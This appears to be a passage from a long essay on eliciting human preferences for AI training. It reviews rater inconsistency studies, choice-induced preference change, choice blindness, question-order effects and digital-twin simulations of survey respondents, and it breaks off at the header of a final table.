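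In PRISM, only 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had exactly the same prompt, answer and model. In 70 of the others, the two answers weren't identical. The paper's appendix also gives a much higher rate of inconsistency, 55 percent of 43,933 pairs, without explaining why there are so many more pairs, possibly because PRISM participants rated several answers to each prompt. If these pairs were matched only by prompt, anyone who liked one answer better than another would count as inconsistent.

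### The greeting and the reactor

Of the 44 identical pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 as non-attitudes. In one of these, a person wrote "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated it 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They attributed another 14 to constructed preferences, such as one person's ratings of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. They classified four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

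We can't infer from these proportions how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues sorted only cases that were already inconsistent. They also relied on their own reading of the content, generally calling a rating a non-attitude if they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about the exchange. That rule largely explains why they put all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, in this group.

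Even the greeting has another possible explanation. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X* that participants in the original study first saw answers from up to four models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with the numbers hidden. Participants might reasonably rate the same plain greeting higher next to three clumsy ones than next to three charming ones. After the first turn, they rated two answers from the same model, so two identical replies could have appeared together, and comparing their ratings wouldn't test whether a preference lasted over time.

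The most extreme wording effect involved two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. On average, participants rated the first version 79.6 and the second 64.7. Evenly balanced noise wouldn't produce that gap, so the wording seems to have pushed people in the same direction. But only the first version mentioned ignoring alarms, so some raters may have thought it described a more dangerous act.

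For two requests about finding security flaws in an app, more than a fifth of participants gave ratings over 30 points apart, but the average ratings were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3. Random error could explain this, or the difference in wording could have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

In a large sample, raters who click at random only shrink the preferred answer's lead, but a wording or order effect that pushes most raters the same way can change which answer the AI is trained to prefer.

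### Would removing inconsistent raters change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of the PluriHarms requests. They didn't identify these raters by asking the same question twice. They grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same size from all their ratings

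A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of weak or missing preferences. But Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately wrote requests that ranged from harmless to clearly harmful. Someone who rates a question about supporting a friend who self-harms 5 and a request for self-harm methods 95 is distinguishing between them, but this raises their ratio and makes them look less consistent than someone who rates everything about self-harm 90.

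This may also help explain why people with low ratios rated requests as more harmful, by an average of 13.2 points, than people with high ratios did. The paper's abstract describes this difference as the shift caused by filtering, but the two groups are halves of one sample, so removing the less consistent, high-ratio half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

The appendix doesn't clearly support the 18.6 percent either. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half reversed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3 percent), and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed 11. Together these make 18.7 percent, so the headline figure may combine them. The choice of raters clearly affects verdicts in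 small samples, but these results don't show which group judged the requests better.

### Other explanations and signs of real preferences

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that richer noise models could handle the problem, for example by estimating how reliable each rater is. They reply that this would treat all unstable ratings alike, although some need to be discarded and others call for a better question. They also think it can be reasonable to train on some variation as a weak preference, such as when a person chooses A in 75 percent of contexts. Their four kinds are useful for deciding what to do only if ratings can be sorted reliably, which they haven't shown yet.

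Another objection is that the raters weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that people who passed attention checks and rated clear items consistently were still inconsistent elsewhere, but they show no analysis to support this. Inattention is plausible in at least some cases, such as that of one person who gave 47 points to an answer that only repeated the question, then gave the same answer 1 point.

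There is also evidence that PRISM ratings contain real preferences. Kirk and colleagues trained new models on these ratings and, two years after the original study, invited 530 of the participants back to try them. Participants preferred the trained models to a generic one, which would be surprising if the ratings were mostly noise. However, a model adapted to each person's own ratings did only slightly better than one trained on everyone's. The ratings may reflect what people generally enjoy, including longer and more flattering answers, more than any one person's settled preferences. The personalization method may also have been too weak to find those preferences.

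### Asking the same moral question again

Repeating the same question is a cleaner test than searching old data for similar ones. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers have proposed using such judgments to guide AI systems that help allocate organs. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions recurred, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled.

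Nearly everyone gave the same answer each time when one patient clearly had the stronger claim. In the larger of the two experiments, which had 52 participants in the analysis, people were more than 99 percent stable on average in these clear cases. They made their more common choice 86 to 88 percent of the time in the contested cases, such as a choice between a patient who would gain 25 years of life and another who would gain 20 but had waited longer and could work more afterwards. Someone tossing a coin would score about 59 percent over 20 repetitions, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. Most participants therefore weren't answering at random, which is what Converse thought many of his had done.

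Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes, because in the contested cases people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Their answers were also less stable when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. Such a person may have no settled way to trade years of life against waiting time, or may consider the two patients equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues point out that choices alone don't show whether someone is indifferent or has an unstable preference. These close calls, where answers are least stable, are also the most informative cases for a model that has to learn which differences between patients switch a person's choice.

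In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2026 conference paper, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested more people and analyzed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions 6 to 20 percent of the time. They changed them more often when some differences between the patients favored one patient and some favored the other.

Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each session to see how they weighed the patients' features. Some people came to rely more on the feature they considered most important, while others kept changing the weight they gave to several features. Personal prediction models had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group with the least stable answers and weights than for the most stable group. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because if someone makes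 their usual choice only 86 percent of the time and the rest is random, no model can predict more than 86 percent of their answers.

The people who simplified their decisions may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them, as Hoeffler and Ariely suggested for people who judged noises. An AI should probably follow their earlier answers if they were getting tired, and their later ones if they were working out what mattered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which happened from choices alone and also need people's reasons. The study lasted at most two weeks and used lay people making hypothetical decisions, so transplant doctors' preferences might be more or less stable.

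### A minimal audit

A team collecting ratings can check for the main problems with modest effort. The steps below adapt the guidelines of Ghafouri and colleagues to avoid the difficulties in their data.

1. **Repeat some items.** Show each rater 5 to 8 percent of their items again, at least 20 items later and preferably in another session. Each person needs at least 15 to 20 repeats. If five people rate 2,000 items each at 50 cents per rating, repeating 5 percent adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.
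2. **Keep the setting the same.** If raters first saw an answer next to three others, show them the same three again. Otherwise a changed rating may only reflect a changed comparison.
3. **Include clear cases.** Add items on which any attentive person should agree, such as an answer that only repeats the question. These show how much careful raters vary and help to identify careless ones.
4. **Vary the wording and order at random.** Write equivalent versions of 10 to 15 percent of the items and give each rater one version. Have someone outside the team check that the versions really are equivalent. Swap the order of the answers in the same way.
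5. **Let people say "I can't judge".** Frequent use of this option on one kind of item suggests that many people have no preference about it, or that the instructions are unclear.

The team should analyze greetings, factual answers and contested moral questions separately, since an overall average could hide instability in the contested ones. If a rater is also inconsistent on clear cases, inattention is the most likely explanation. If ratings are steady on clear cases but vary on contested ones, the variation may reflect close calls or unformed preferences, and the team should record the split instead of forcing a verdict. If two equivalent wordings get different average ratings, that suggests a problem with the question, which adding more raters won't fix.

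Twenty repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency precisely. Someone who is truly consistent 80 percent of the time could easily match their earlier answers on 12 to 19 of them. Before removing anyone's ratings, the team should train one reward model with those ratings and one without, then test which better predicts new answers that people repeat when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know whether filtering produces a better model.

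## Measuring what asking and choosing do to a preference

Showing raters the same item twice is a fair test of whether their preference is settled only if the first answer doesn't affect the second. If picking an answer makes people like it more, their later ratings will agree with their earlier ones, and an auditor will mistake this agreement for a settled preference. Anyone eliciting preferences therefore needs to know how much a question changes the preference it measures. This is harder to find out than it seems, and for half a century psychologists relied on an experiment that could show a change where there was none.

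### A toaster, a lamp and a second rating

The psychologist Jack Brehm ran that experiment in the 1950s and described it in *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*. He told 225 female students in Minnesota that they were taking part in consumer research. Each student rated eight products, including a toaster, a desk lamp and a portable radio, on a scale from 1 to 8. As payment, she could choose one of two products. Brehm had secretly used her ratings to select the pair so that the choice was either close or fairly easy. He boxed the chosen product, tied it with string and put it with her belongings. She then rated all eight again.

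Among women who received no further information about the products, a close choice raised the rating of the chosen product by 0.26 points and lowered the rating of the rejected one by 0.66. The gap between the two grew by 0.92 points, which psychologists call the *spreading of alternatives*. After an easier choice, the gap grew by 0.62 points. Another group received a product as a gift instead of choosing one, and on average rated it no higher afterwards.

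Brehm explained the spread with his adviser Leon Festinger's theory of *cognitive dissonance*. Someone who picks the toaster has to accept its faults and give up the lamp's good points. This is uncomfortable, so she comes to think better of the toaster and worse of the lamp. Other psychologists prefer *self-perception theory*, in which people work out what they like partly by observing what they do. Under this theory, she would remember taking the toaster and conclude that she must like it.

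### How a fixed preference can seem to change

In 2010 Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, pointed out that the same ratings could come from people whose preferences never moved. Suppose a student truly likes the toaster at 6 and the lamp at 5. Her first ratings are slightly off, and she gives both 5.5. The experimenter sees a tie and offers her the pair. She picks the toaster, because she does like it better. The second time she rates both accurately, at 6 and 5. The experimenter then calculates:

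spread = new gap − old gap = (6 − 5) − (5.5 − 5.5) = 1

The toaster seems to have gained half a point and the lamp to have lost half a point, as dissonance theory predicts, but her preference has not changed.

Averaging over many students doesn't remove this error. When a student rates two products equally but likes one more, her first ratings must have been too high for the one she likes less or too low for the other. The experimenter can then learn from her choice which one she likes more. If she had preferred the lamp, she would probably have picked it, and its rating would have been the one to rise the second time.

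Brehm's gift group doesn't solve the problem, because those students never revealed which of two products they would have picked. He also dropped 48 students who chose the product they had rated lower, while the gift group still included people who would have done the same. Brehm found that the dropped students' ratings, if anything, also shifted in favor of what they had chosen. But we would expect the same shift from rating errors, because someone who picks the product she rated lower has probably misrated at least one of them, and her next rating is likely to be more accurate.

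The same mistake can occur without any ratings. In a study that Chen and Risen discuss, psychologists let four-year-olds choose between two stickers they seemed to like equally, then between the rejected sticker and a third one. The children took the rejected sticker 37 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for children who hadn't made a first choice. This looks as though rejecting a sticker made them like it less.

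But if a child has a fixed ranking of stickers A, B and C, there are six possible rankings. If she picks A over B, only three remain: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of them, so she should pick B over C about a third of the time. The children's 37 percent is close to that, but the psychologists had compared it with 50 percent.

Chen and Risen also proposed a better control. They had 80 people rank fifteen art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice between the two rankings, and half made it after both. In the second group, the choice can't have caused a change in the rankings, because it hadn't happened yet. They repeated the study with 100 people who knew the choice would decide which poster they took home.

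| | Spread when people chose between the rankings | Spread when people chose after both rankings |
|---|---|---|
| First study | 2.20 places | 1.75 places |
| Second study | 1.94 places | 0.94 places |

In the first study, most of the apparent effect of choosing showed up before anyone had chosen, and the rest could easily be due to chance. In the second, about half of the spread remained after subtracting the control, but this remainder fell just short of statistical significance.

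Chen and Risen went too far when they also offered a proof that rating errors always produce a positive spread under a few mild assumptions. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (2015), Alós-Ferrer and Shi built a model that meets those assumptions but can produce no spread or a negative one. They showed that the claim does hold when the two first ratings are identical, as in the toaster and lamp example, and they agreed that researchers should stop using the traditional design.

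### What is left after the correction

Researchers have since run many experiments that avoid the problem. One method is to let people believe they have made a choice when they haven't, as a team led by Tali Sharot did in 2010. Participants thought a screen had flashed the names of two holiday destinations too quickly to read, and they had to pick one anyway. The screen had actually shown nonsense. When participants learned which destination they had supposedly picked, they rated it higher than before. Their ratings didn't change when a computer made the choice.

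Studies that correct the design flaw suggest that choosing does change preferences, by a modest amount. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) summarized four of these studies and put the effect at 0.26 standard deviations, less than half of the 0.61 that an earlier review had found with the flawed design. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) covered 43 corrected studies with 2,191 people and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.32 to 0.49. It found no sign that unpublished failures explain the result.

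It is less clear how long the change lasts. Sharot's team reported changes in ratings up to three years after a choice. But Izuma and Murayama point out that people in that study made the control choices three years later than the others, which may have made those control choices noisier. They also note that the team didn't report a significant difference between the two conditions at three years.

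The most careful negative result comes from *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), a preregistered study that used lotteries paying real money. One lottery gave a 32 percent chance of £4.70 and otherwise £1.50. In the first stage, some participants saw it next to a plainly worse lottery, for example one with the same odds but a top prize of £4.50, so they chose it. Others saw it next to a plainly better one, with a top prize of £4.90, so they rejected it. In the second stage, everyone chose between the original lottery and a new one, such as a 38 percent chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70.

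Each participant did this with eight lotteries. If choosing a lottery makes people like it more, the first group should have picked the original lotteries more often in the second stage. On average, they picked them 6.05 times out of eight, compared with 6.02 for the group that had rejected them and 6.06 for people who hadn't seen them before. Alós-Ferrer and Granic had planned to recruit 650 participants, which would have given them a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, half the size that Enisman and colleagues found. They ended up with 586 usable participants, but were still likely to detect a large effect if there was one.

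These findings can both be right, because the experiments differ. The lottery study used real money and well-defined options, and it measured later choices. Most of the other studies used ratings of things like paintings or holiday destinations, often without consequences. A more important difference may be that the first choice between lotteries involved no trade-off. Someone who takes £4.70 over £4.50 at the same odds gives up nothing, so dissonance theory predicts no discomfort. She also knows exactly why she chose it, so she learns nothing about her tastes from the choice. Alós-Ferrer and Granic say their result leaves open what happens when each option has something the other lacks.

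People who elicit preferences mostly ask about choices of that kind. The cancer patient who picks the milder drug gives up six months of life, and may well look for reasons to be content with that. The lottery result is therefore less reassuring for the doctor than for an economist who studies simple gambles.

### Changes that come before the answer

Some of the change may happen while people are still thinking. Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, had 178 people rate snacks from 1 to 100, choose between pairs of them, and rate them again. Two of the three groups also rated both snacks in each pair while they were choosing. By the time these two groups reported a choice, their ratings had moved apart in favor of the snack they picked, by 4.0 points in one group and 6.5 in the other. In the final ratings, this spread had shrunk to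 about 2 points in both groups.

Part of the larger figure may reflect how people used the scale. People in the group with the 6.5-point spread could indicate their choice only through the ratings, so they had a reason to set the sliders clearly apart. The other group clicked on the snack they wanted as a separate step. The final spread was about the same in both groups and in the group that hadn't rated the snacks while choosing.

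Rating errors alone don't account for these results. If preferences never changed and each rating were equally noisy, ratings made before and after a choice would predict it equally well. Lee and Holyoak found that the later ratings matched the choices better. In *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, Lee and Pezzulo (2026) suggest how this could happen. A person first rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both taste good. Taste doesn't help her choose between them, so she considers which is healthier and picks the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates the two again, so she now rates the orange higher.

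The question in this example may only have helped her apply a basic value, in Fischhoff's sense, to snacks, in which case the change is no reason to distrust her second answer. But if the effect comes from having to justify a choice, as dissonance theory holds, her first answer may be the better guide. A spread in the ratings looks the same in either case, so it can't be used to decide which answer to trust.

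Small changes could also add up over a long questionnaire. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, a paper on repeated choices among a limited set of items, found that people's later choices best fit a model in which each choice raised the value of the chosen item and lowered the value of the rejected one.

### Defending a choice that someone else made

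Another method is to change the person's answer without telling them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, showed 40 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then slid the chosen photograph across the table, and for some pairs the participant explained the choice. In three of these pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to pass over the other photograph instead.

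Participants noticed the swap at once in 11 percent of cases and while rating the faces in another 9 percent. In a further 13 percent, they said after the experiment that something had seemed odd. In the remaining two thirds, they explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

Participants later chose between all the pairs again, this time without any swaps. They picked the same face as before 93 percent of the time when the pair had not been swapped earlier, but returned to their original choice only 57 percent of the time when it had. At the end, they rated each face on its own. They rated the faces they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the ones they had rejected on a ten-point scale when there had been no swap, but only 0.2 points higher when there had been one. Most of this difference came from higher ratings for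 the faces they had originally rejected.

The experimenter decided which pairs to swap without regard to what the participant preferred, so rating errors can't explain the result in the way they explain Brehm's. But participants also looked longer at swapped faces, and people tend to like things more after seeing them for longer. A second experiment tested whether this explained the result. One group went through the card trick again, and another spent ten seconds holding the face they had rejected, knowing they had rejected it. The second group stuck to their original choice 78 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent after a swap.

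That comparison barely reaches statistical significance. It also treats each pair of faces as a separate observation, although the 20 people in each group supplied three pairs apiece and one person's answers are probably similar. Longer viewing may therefore explain more of the effect than Johansson and colleagues allow.

When participants didn't notice the swap, they returned to their original choice only 44 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when they did. Believing in the false choice probably explains part of this gap. But people with a strong preference for one face are also more likely to notice the swap, and would have chosen that face again anyway. The overall figure of 57 percent doesn't have this problem.

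Johansson and colleagues cite a later experiment as evidence against the possibility that participants noticed more swaps than they admitted and played along. The experiment measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened when they reported a swap, but reacted to unreported swaps as they did to unaltered choices.

The participants picked the same face 93 percent of the time when nobody interfered, which makes them more consistent than many of the raters in the previous section. They may therefore have had a mild preference about the faces, strong enough to produce the same answer twice but too weak to withstand false evidence about what they had said. Johansson and colleagues conclude more broadly that believing one has made a choice can change a preference, even if one never made that choice.

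### Political attitudes a week later

Because choices between faces may seem trivial, the same group of researchers also tested moral and political opinions. In 2012 they altered people's written answers to moral questions then in the Swedish news, and participants caught only about half of the changes. Before the 2010 Swedish election, they surveyed voters on issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions, secretly changed some answers to move each voter towards the other side, and asked the voters to explain the answers. Voters noticed no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and 92 percent of voters accepted a total score that placed them in the opposing coalition.

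Neither result shows that the new attitudes lasted. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 140 people and repeated the experiment with 232. They reversed some of each person's answers on political issues. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while another also gave arguments for them. Participants corrected about half of the alterations. When they answered the same questions a week later, their attitudes had still shifted towards the false answers on average, and the group that had given arguments had shifted considerably more.

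That difference matters because people often ask for reasons to check whether an answer is genuine. A fluent explanation is weak evidence that the attitude existed beforehand, since people can explain an answer they never gave. Asking for the explanation may also make them more likely to keep the answer. The experiments don't show how often this happens when nobody has tampered with the answer, but an honest mistake could have a similar effect. A patient who means to pick the milder drug, ticks the wrong box, and is then asked why might talk herself into preferring the stronger one.

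This evidence also extends no further than a week. An attitude that shifts for a week could be back where it started after a month, as the valuations were in the experiments that retested people after six to eight weeks.

### Asking people what they intend to do

Questions can affect behavior as well as ratings. Before the 1984 American presidential election, Anthony Greenwald and colleagues phoned a small group of students and asked whether they expected to vote. About 87 percent of them voted, compared with 62 percent of students who weren't asked. Researchers call this the *question-behavior effect*. The original result now looks far too large. Smith, Gerber and Orlich repeated the experiment with many more voters in 2003 and found no clear effect.

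Three reviews have combined evidence from voting, health, shopping and other areas. To make their results easier to compare, the last column shows what each would mean for something that half of people would do without being asked.

| Review | Evidence | Average effect, in standard deviations | Share who would do it if asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, 2016 | 116 published tests | 0.24 | About 61% |
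| Wilding and colleagues, 2016 | 94 tests from 66 studies | 0.14 | About 56% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015 | Randomized trials on health behavior | 0.09 | About 54% |

Estimates are lower in reviews that give more weight to carefully designed studies, and Wilding and colleagues found smaller effects in studies with a lower risk of bias. Wood and colleagues found larger effects when the behavior is easy and socially approved. For most purposes, asking about an intention probably makes a small difference to behavior.

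This effect can occur without a change in what people want. A question about flu shots may remind people to get one, prompt them to make a plan, or make them feel they have promised to get one. Wood and colleagues found little support for several of the usual explanations, including dissonance. The wider evidence for dissonance theory has also weakened. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* discusses a recent failure to replicate another of its classic experiments, in which people agree to argue for a view they don't hold and then move towards it.

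The method is more useful than the result to someone trying to elicit preferences. Researchers could look up who voted without asking anyone, so they could compare people who had been asked with people who hadn't. When the only evidence of a preference is what people say, researchers can't make this comparison, and the effect of the first question is much harder to isolate.

### Does a judgment exist before the question?

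Zheng Wang, Jerome Busemeyer and colleagues have tried to express the third umpire's view mathematically. They borrow the probability rules of quantum physics, in which a particle may have no definite position until someone measures it, but they don't claim that the brain works as a quantum computer. In their models, a person has no definite answer before a question, only a tendency towards each possible answer. Answering puts the person into a definite state, and the next question starts from that state.

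A simple version uses only an arrow on a sheet of paper. Each question has a "yes" line and a "no" line at right angles to it. The chance of answering yes is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the "yes" line. Answering moves the arrow onto the line for the answer given.

Suppose the "yes" lines for questions A and B are 30 degrees apart, and the person's arrow is 30 degrees from B's line and 60 degrees from A's. If B comes first, the chance of a yes to B is cos² 30°, or 75 percent. If A comes first, the person says yes to A with a probability of 25 percent, and a yes to B then follows 75 percent of the time. Otherwise they say no to A, and a yes to B follows only 25 percent of the time. The total chance of a yes to B is now

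0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375

So asking A first halves the share of people who say yes to B.

Many theories allow for order effects. The quantum models also make an exact prediction about them: the share of people who give the same answer to both questions, two yeses or two noes, should be the same in either order. In the example it is 75 percent both ways. To see why this holds generally, let A and B stand for the mathematical operations that keep the part of the arrow lying in the "yes" direction for each question. Applying such an operation twice is the same as applying it once, so AA = A. The chance of two matching answers when A comes first is the average, over the person's state, of

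ABA + (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the order of the questions can't affect the total.

A 1997 Gallup poll provides a good test. It asked Americans whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether Al Gore was. Half heard the question about Clinton first. Leaving out people with no opinion, they answered as follows:

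| Answer | Clinton first | Gore first |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 49.0% | 56.3% |
| Only Clinton is | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Only Gore is | 17.7% | 19.9% |
| Neither is | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| **Same answer for both** | **77.9%** | **77.6%** |

Gore's rating was 76 percent when people judged him first but 67 percent when they had just judged Clinton, yet the share of matching answers hardly changed. In 2014 Wang and colleagues reported that the prediction held well across 70 national surveys. They expect it to fail when the questions themselves supply new information, because the model leaves out how that information changes the person's state.

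This is an impressive result for a prediction with no adjustable numbers in it. But it doesn't show that people had no opinion of Gore until Gallup asked. Suppose everyone has a fixed opinion of both men, and a third of people simply repeat their first answer when they hear the second question, perhaps to seem consistent. If *m* is the share of people whose real opinions of the two men match, the share of matching answers is

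⅓ + ⅔ × m

This formula doesn't include the order of the questions either. Based on the opinions people gave when each man came first, it predicts that Gore's rating will fall to about 69 percent after a question about Clinton, and Clinton's will rise from 53 to 61 percent after one about Gore. The actual figures were 67 and 59 percent, within the poll's margin of error. In 2018 Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder showed that a range of models that use ordinary probabilities satisfy the same equality.

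The simplest quantum model, with one arrow on a flat sheet, does worse. It implies that people who say yes to the first question are equally likely to say yes to the second, whichever question comes first. In the Gallup poll, 92 percent of those who first called Clinton honest then said the same of Gore, but only 74 percent of those who first called Gore honest then said the same of Clinton. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci found in 2016 that this kind of model fails on other surveys too. Versions with more dimensions avoid the problem but have more numbers to adjust.

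White, Pothos and Busemeyer tested the idea more directly in 2014. They showed people two images, such as advertisements, one pleasant and one unpleasant. Everyone rated the second image, but only some had also rated the first. Those who had rated the first image gave lower ratings to an unpleasant second image, and higher ratings to a pleasant one, than those who hadn't. A quantum model predicted this pattern because, in the model, expressing an impression changes the state from which the next judgment starts.

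The experiment is good evidence that stating an impression affects the next impression, even without a choice. This effect could occur even if the first impression was already definite before it was stated, because a person who has just rated a pleasant advertisement 8 out of 9 has a clear standard for judging the next advertisement, and someone who only looked at it may not.

### Control conditions for an elicitor

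Each of these effects calls for a different comparison, and an elicitor has to assign people to the two sides of it at random.

| Possible effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Choosing changes later ratings | Some people choose between two rounds of ratings, and others choose after both |
| Looking at an option longer makes people like it | Some people see the option for the same time without choosing it |
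| Giving reasons strengthens an answer | Some people explain their first answer, and others only confirm it |
| Asking about an intention changes behavior | Some people get no question, and records show what everyone did |
| An earlier question changes a later answer | Each question comes first for some people |
| The change is only temporary | Both groups answer again after a week, and again after a few months |

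In all of these comparisons, the elicitor should keep everyone in the analysis, including people who contradict their earlier answers. Dropping them brings back the problem with Brehm's 48 students. The questions also must not contain other cues, such as an anchor or a displayed prediction of the answer, unless both groups see the same ones.

The groups need to be large. As a rule of thumb, an experiment comparing two separate groups needs about 16/d² people in each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations. That means about 100 people per group for the 0.40 that Enisman and colleagues found, 400 for an effect of 0.2, and nearly 2,000 for the 0.09 in the review of health trials. A team that compares 30 raters with 30 others and finds no difference has learned very little about whether its questions change raters' preferences.

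The doctor has only one patient, so there is no control group. It still helps to write down the patient's first answer before asking for reasons, and to ask again on another day without reading that answer back.

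## Predicting an answer instead of asking for it

If asking about a preference can change it, it may seem better to predict the answer. An AI that had read the cancer patient's emails, medical records and old survey answers could predict which drug the patient would choose, without tiring them or making them defend an answer. To judge such a prediction, we have to decide what it should match.

### Three targets for a prediction

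One can try to predict the answer a person would give to one particular question, their average answer over many ways of asking, or a value they have held all along. These three differ when the person has not yet formed the value, but they are nearly the same for a lifelong tea drinker, who says "tea" however the waiter asks.

Suppose the patient has a 90 percent chance of choosing the stronger drug if the doctor begins with the survival figures, and a 10 percent chance if the doctor begins with what an ordinary day would be like. An AI that knows how the doctor will begin can predict the answer correctly 90 percent of the time. It has learned how the patient reacts to each opening, but not which drug they wanted beforehand. Similarly, an AI could have used the business students' social security numbers to better predict what they would pay for wine, although the digits had nothing to do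 with their taste.

An average over both openings looks less arbitrary, but somebody has to decide how much each opening counts. With equal weights, the patient's average chance of choosing the stronger drug is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

If four doctors in five begin with the survival figures, and the weights follow that practice, it becomes

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The same patient now appears to favor the stronger drug, but only because of the doctors' habits. Averaging works when people report a stable preference with noise, but here there is no true value to recover, and the weights determine the result.

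Predicting a person's answers accurately isn't enough to show that the person held those values before being asked, because the answers may have been constructed in response to the question.

### How well AI can imitate one person

Researchers now build *digital twins*, language models that imitate a particular person using information about them. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. In the current version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 then imitated each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The researchers withheld the real answers from the model and removed questions that overlapped too much with the interview. Two weeks later, participants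 answered the same questions again.

| Source of the predicted answer | Share matching the person's first answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation using demographics only | 60.4% |
| Simulation using the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation using the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
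| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Knowing someone's age, race and politics was hardly better than guessing the most common answer, but the interviews and surveys helped considerably.

It is usual to divide a simulation's accuracy by people's agreement with themselves. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, a score of 1 then means that the simulation matches a person as well as they match their own answers two weeks later. The best simulation by Claude scores 72.8 / 79.5, or 0.92. This sounds close to perfect, but giving everyone the most common answer already scores 0.75. A more informative figure is how far the simulation gets from the most common answer towards people's own consistency:

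(72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67

So what the AI knew about each person took it about two thirds of the way.

Dividing a digital twin's accuracy by people's own consistency would make the twin look better on a survey full of non-attitudes (answers with no preference behind them). If people answered a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, they would agree with themselves half the time, and any prediction would also be right half the time, so every simulation would get a perfect score of 1.

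A model can predict people's answers more accurately than people repeat them. Someone who says yes at random 80 percent of the time gives the same answer twice with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. A model that always predicts yes is right 80 percent of the time, so it scores 1.18 when its accuracy is divided by that person's consistency. However, if participants remember their first answers, their measured consistency is too high a benchmark.

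Both rounds of the survey also used the same wording, so a person who would answer differently if the question were rephrased can still look perfectly consistent, and their twin can look perfectly accurate. These scores therefore apply only to the wording used. To learn about a person's average answer across wordings, researchers would have to test the same twins on many equivalent versions of each question.

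Some of the twins' success probably reflects things people already had in mind. Park and colleagues report that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the scored questions and gave a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. If someone talks at length about their faith while telling their life story, and the AI then correctly predicts their answer about religion, that is better evidence that they already held the value than a repeated survey answer would be, because they expressed it in a different setting before anyone asked the survey question.

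A failed prediction doesn't prove that a value is unformed. Participants also played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The richer simulations' predictions were off by an average of 0.28 or 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Yet the participants' own choices two weeks later correlated at 0.90 with their first ones, so they had a fairly stable way of playing that the AI failed to predict.

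### Twins on unfamiliar questions

Another large test used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), LLM simulations of these people, called digital twins, predicted their answers to unseen questions with 71.7 percent accuracy. That is 87.7 percent of people's own consistency when answering the same questions twice. But the twins reproduced only about half of the behavioral effects that researchers looked for.

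In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as people's attitudes to hiring algorithms or willingness to share an article. Accuracy depends on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.83.

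| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
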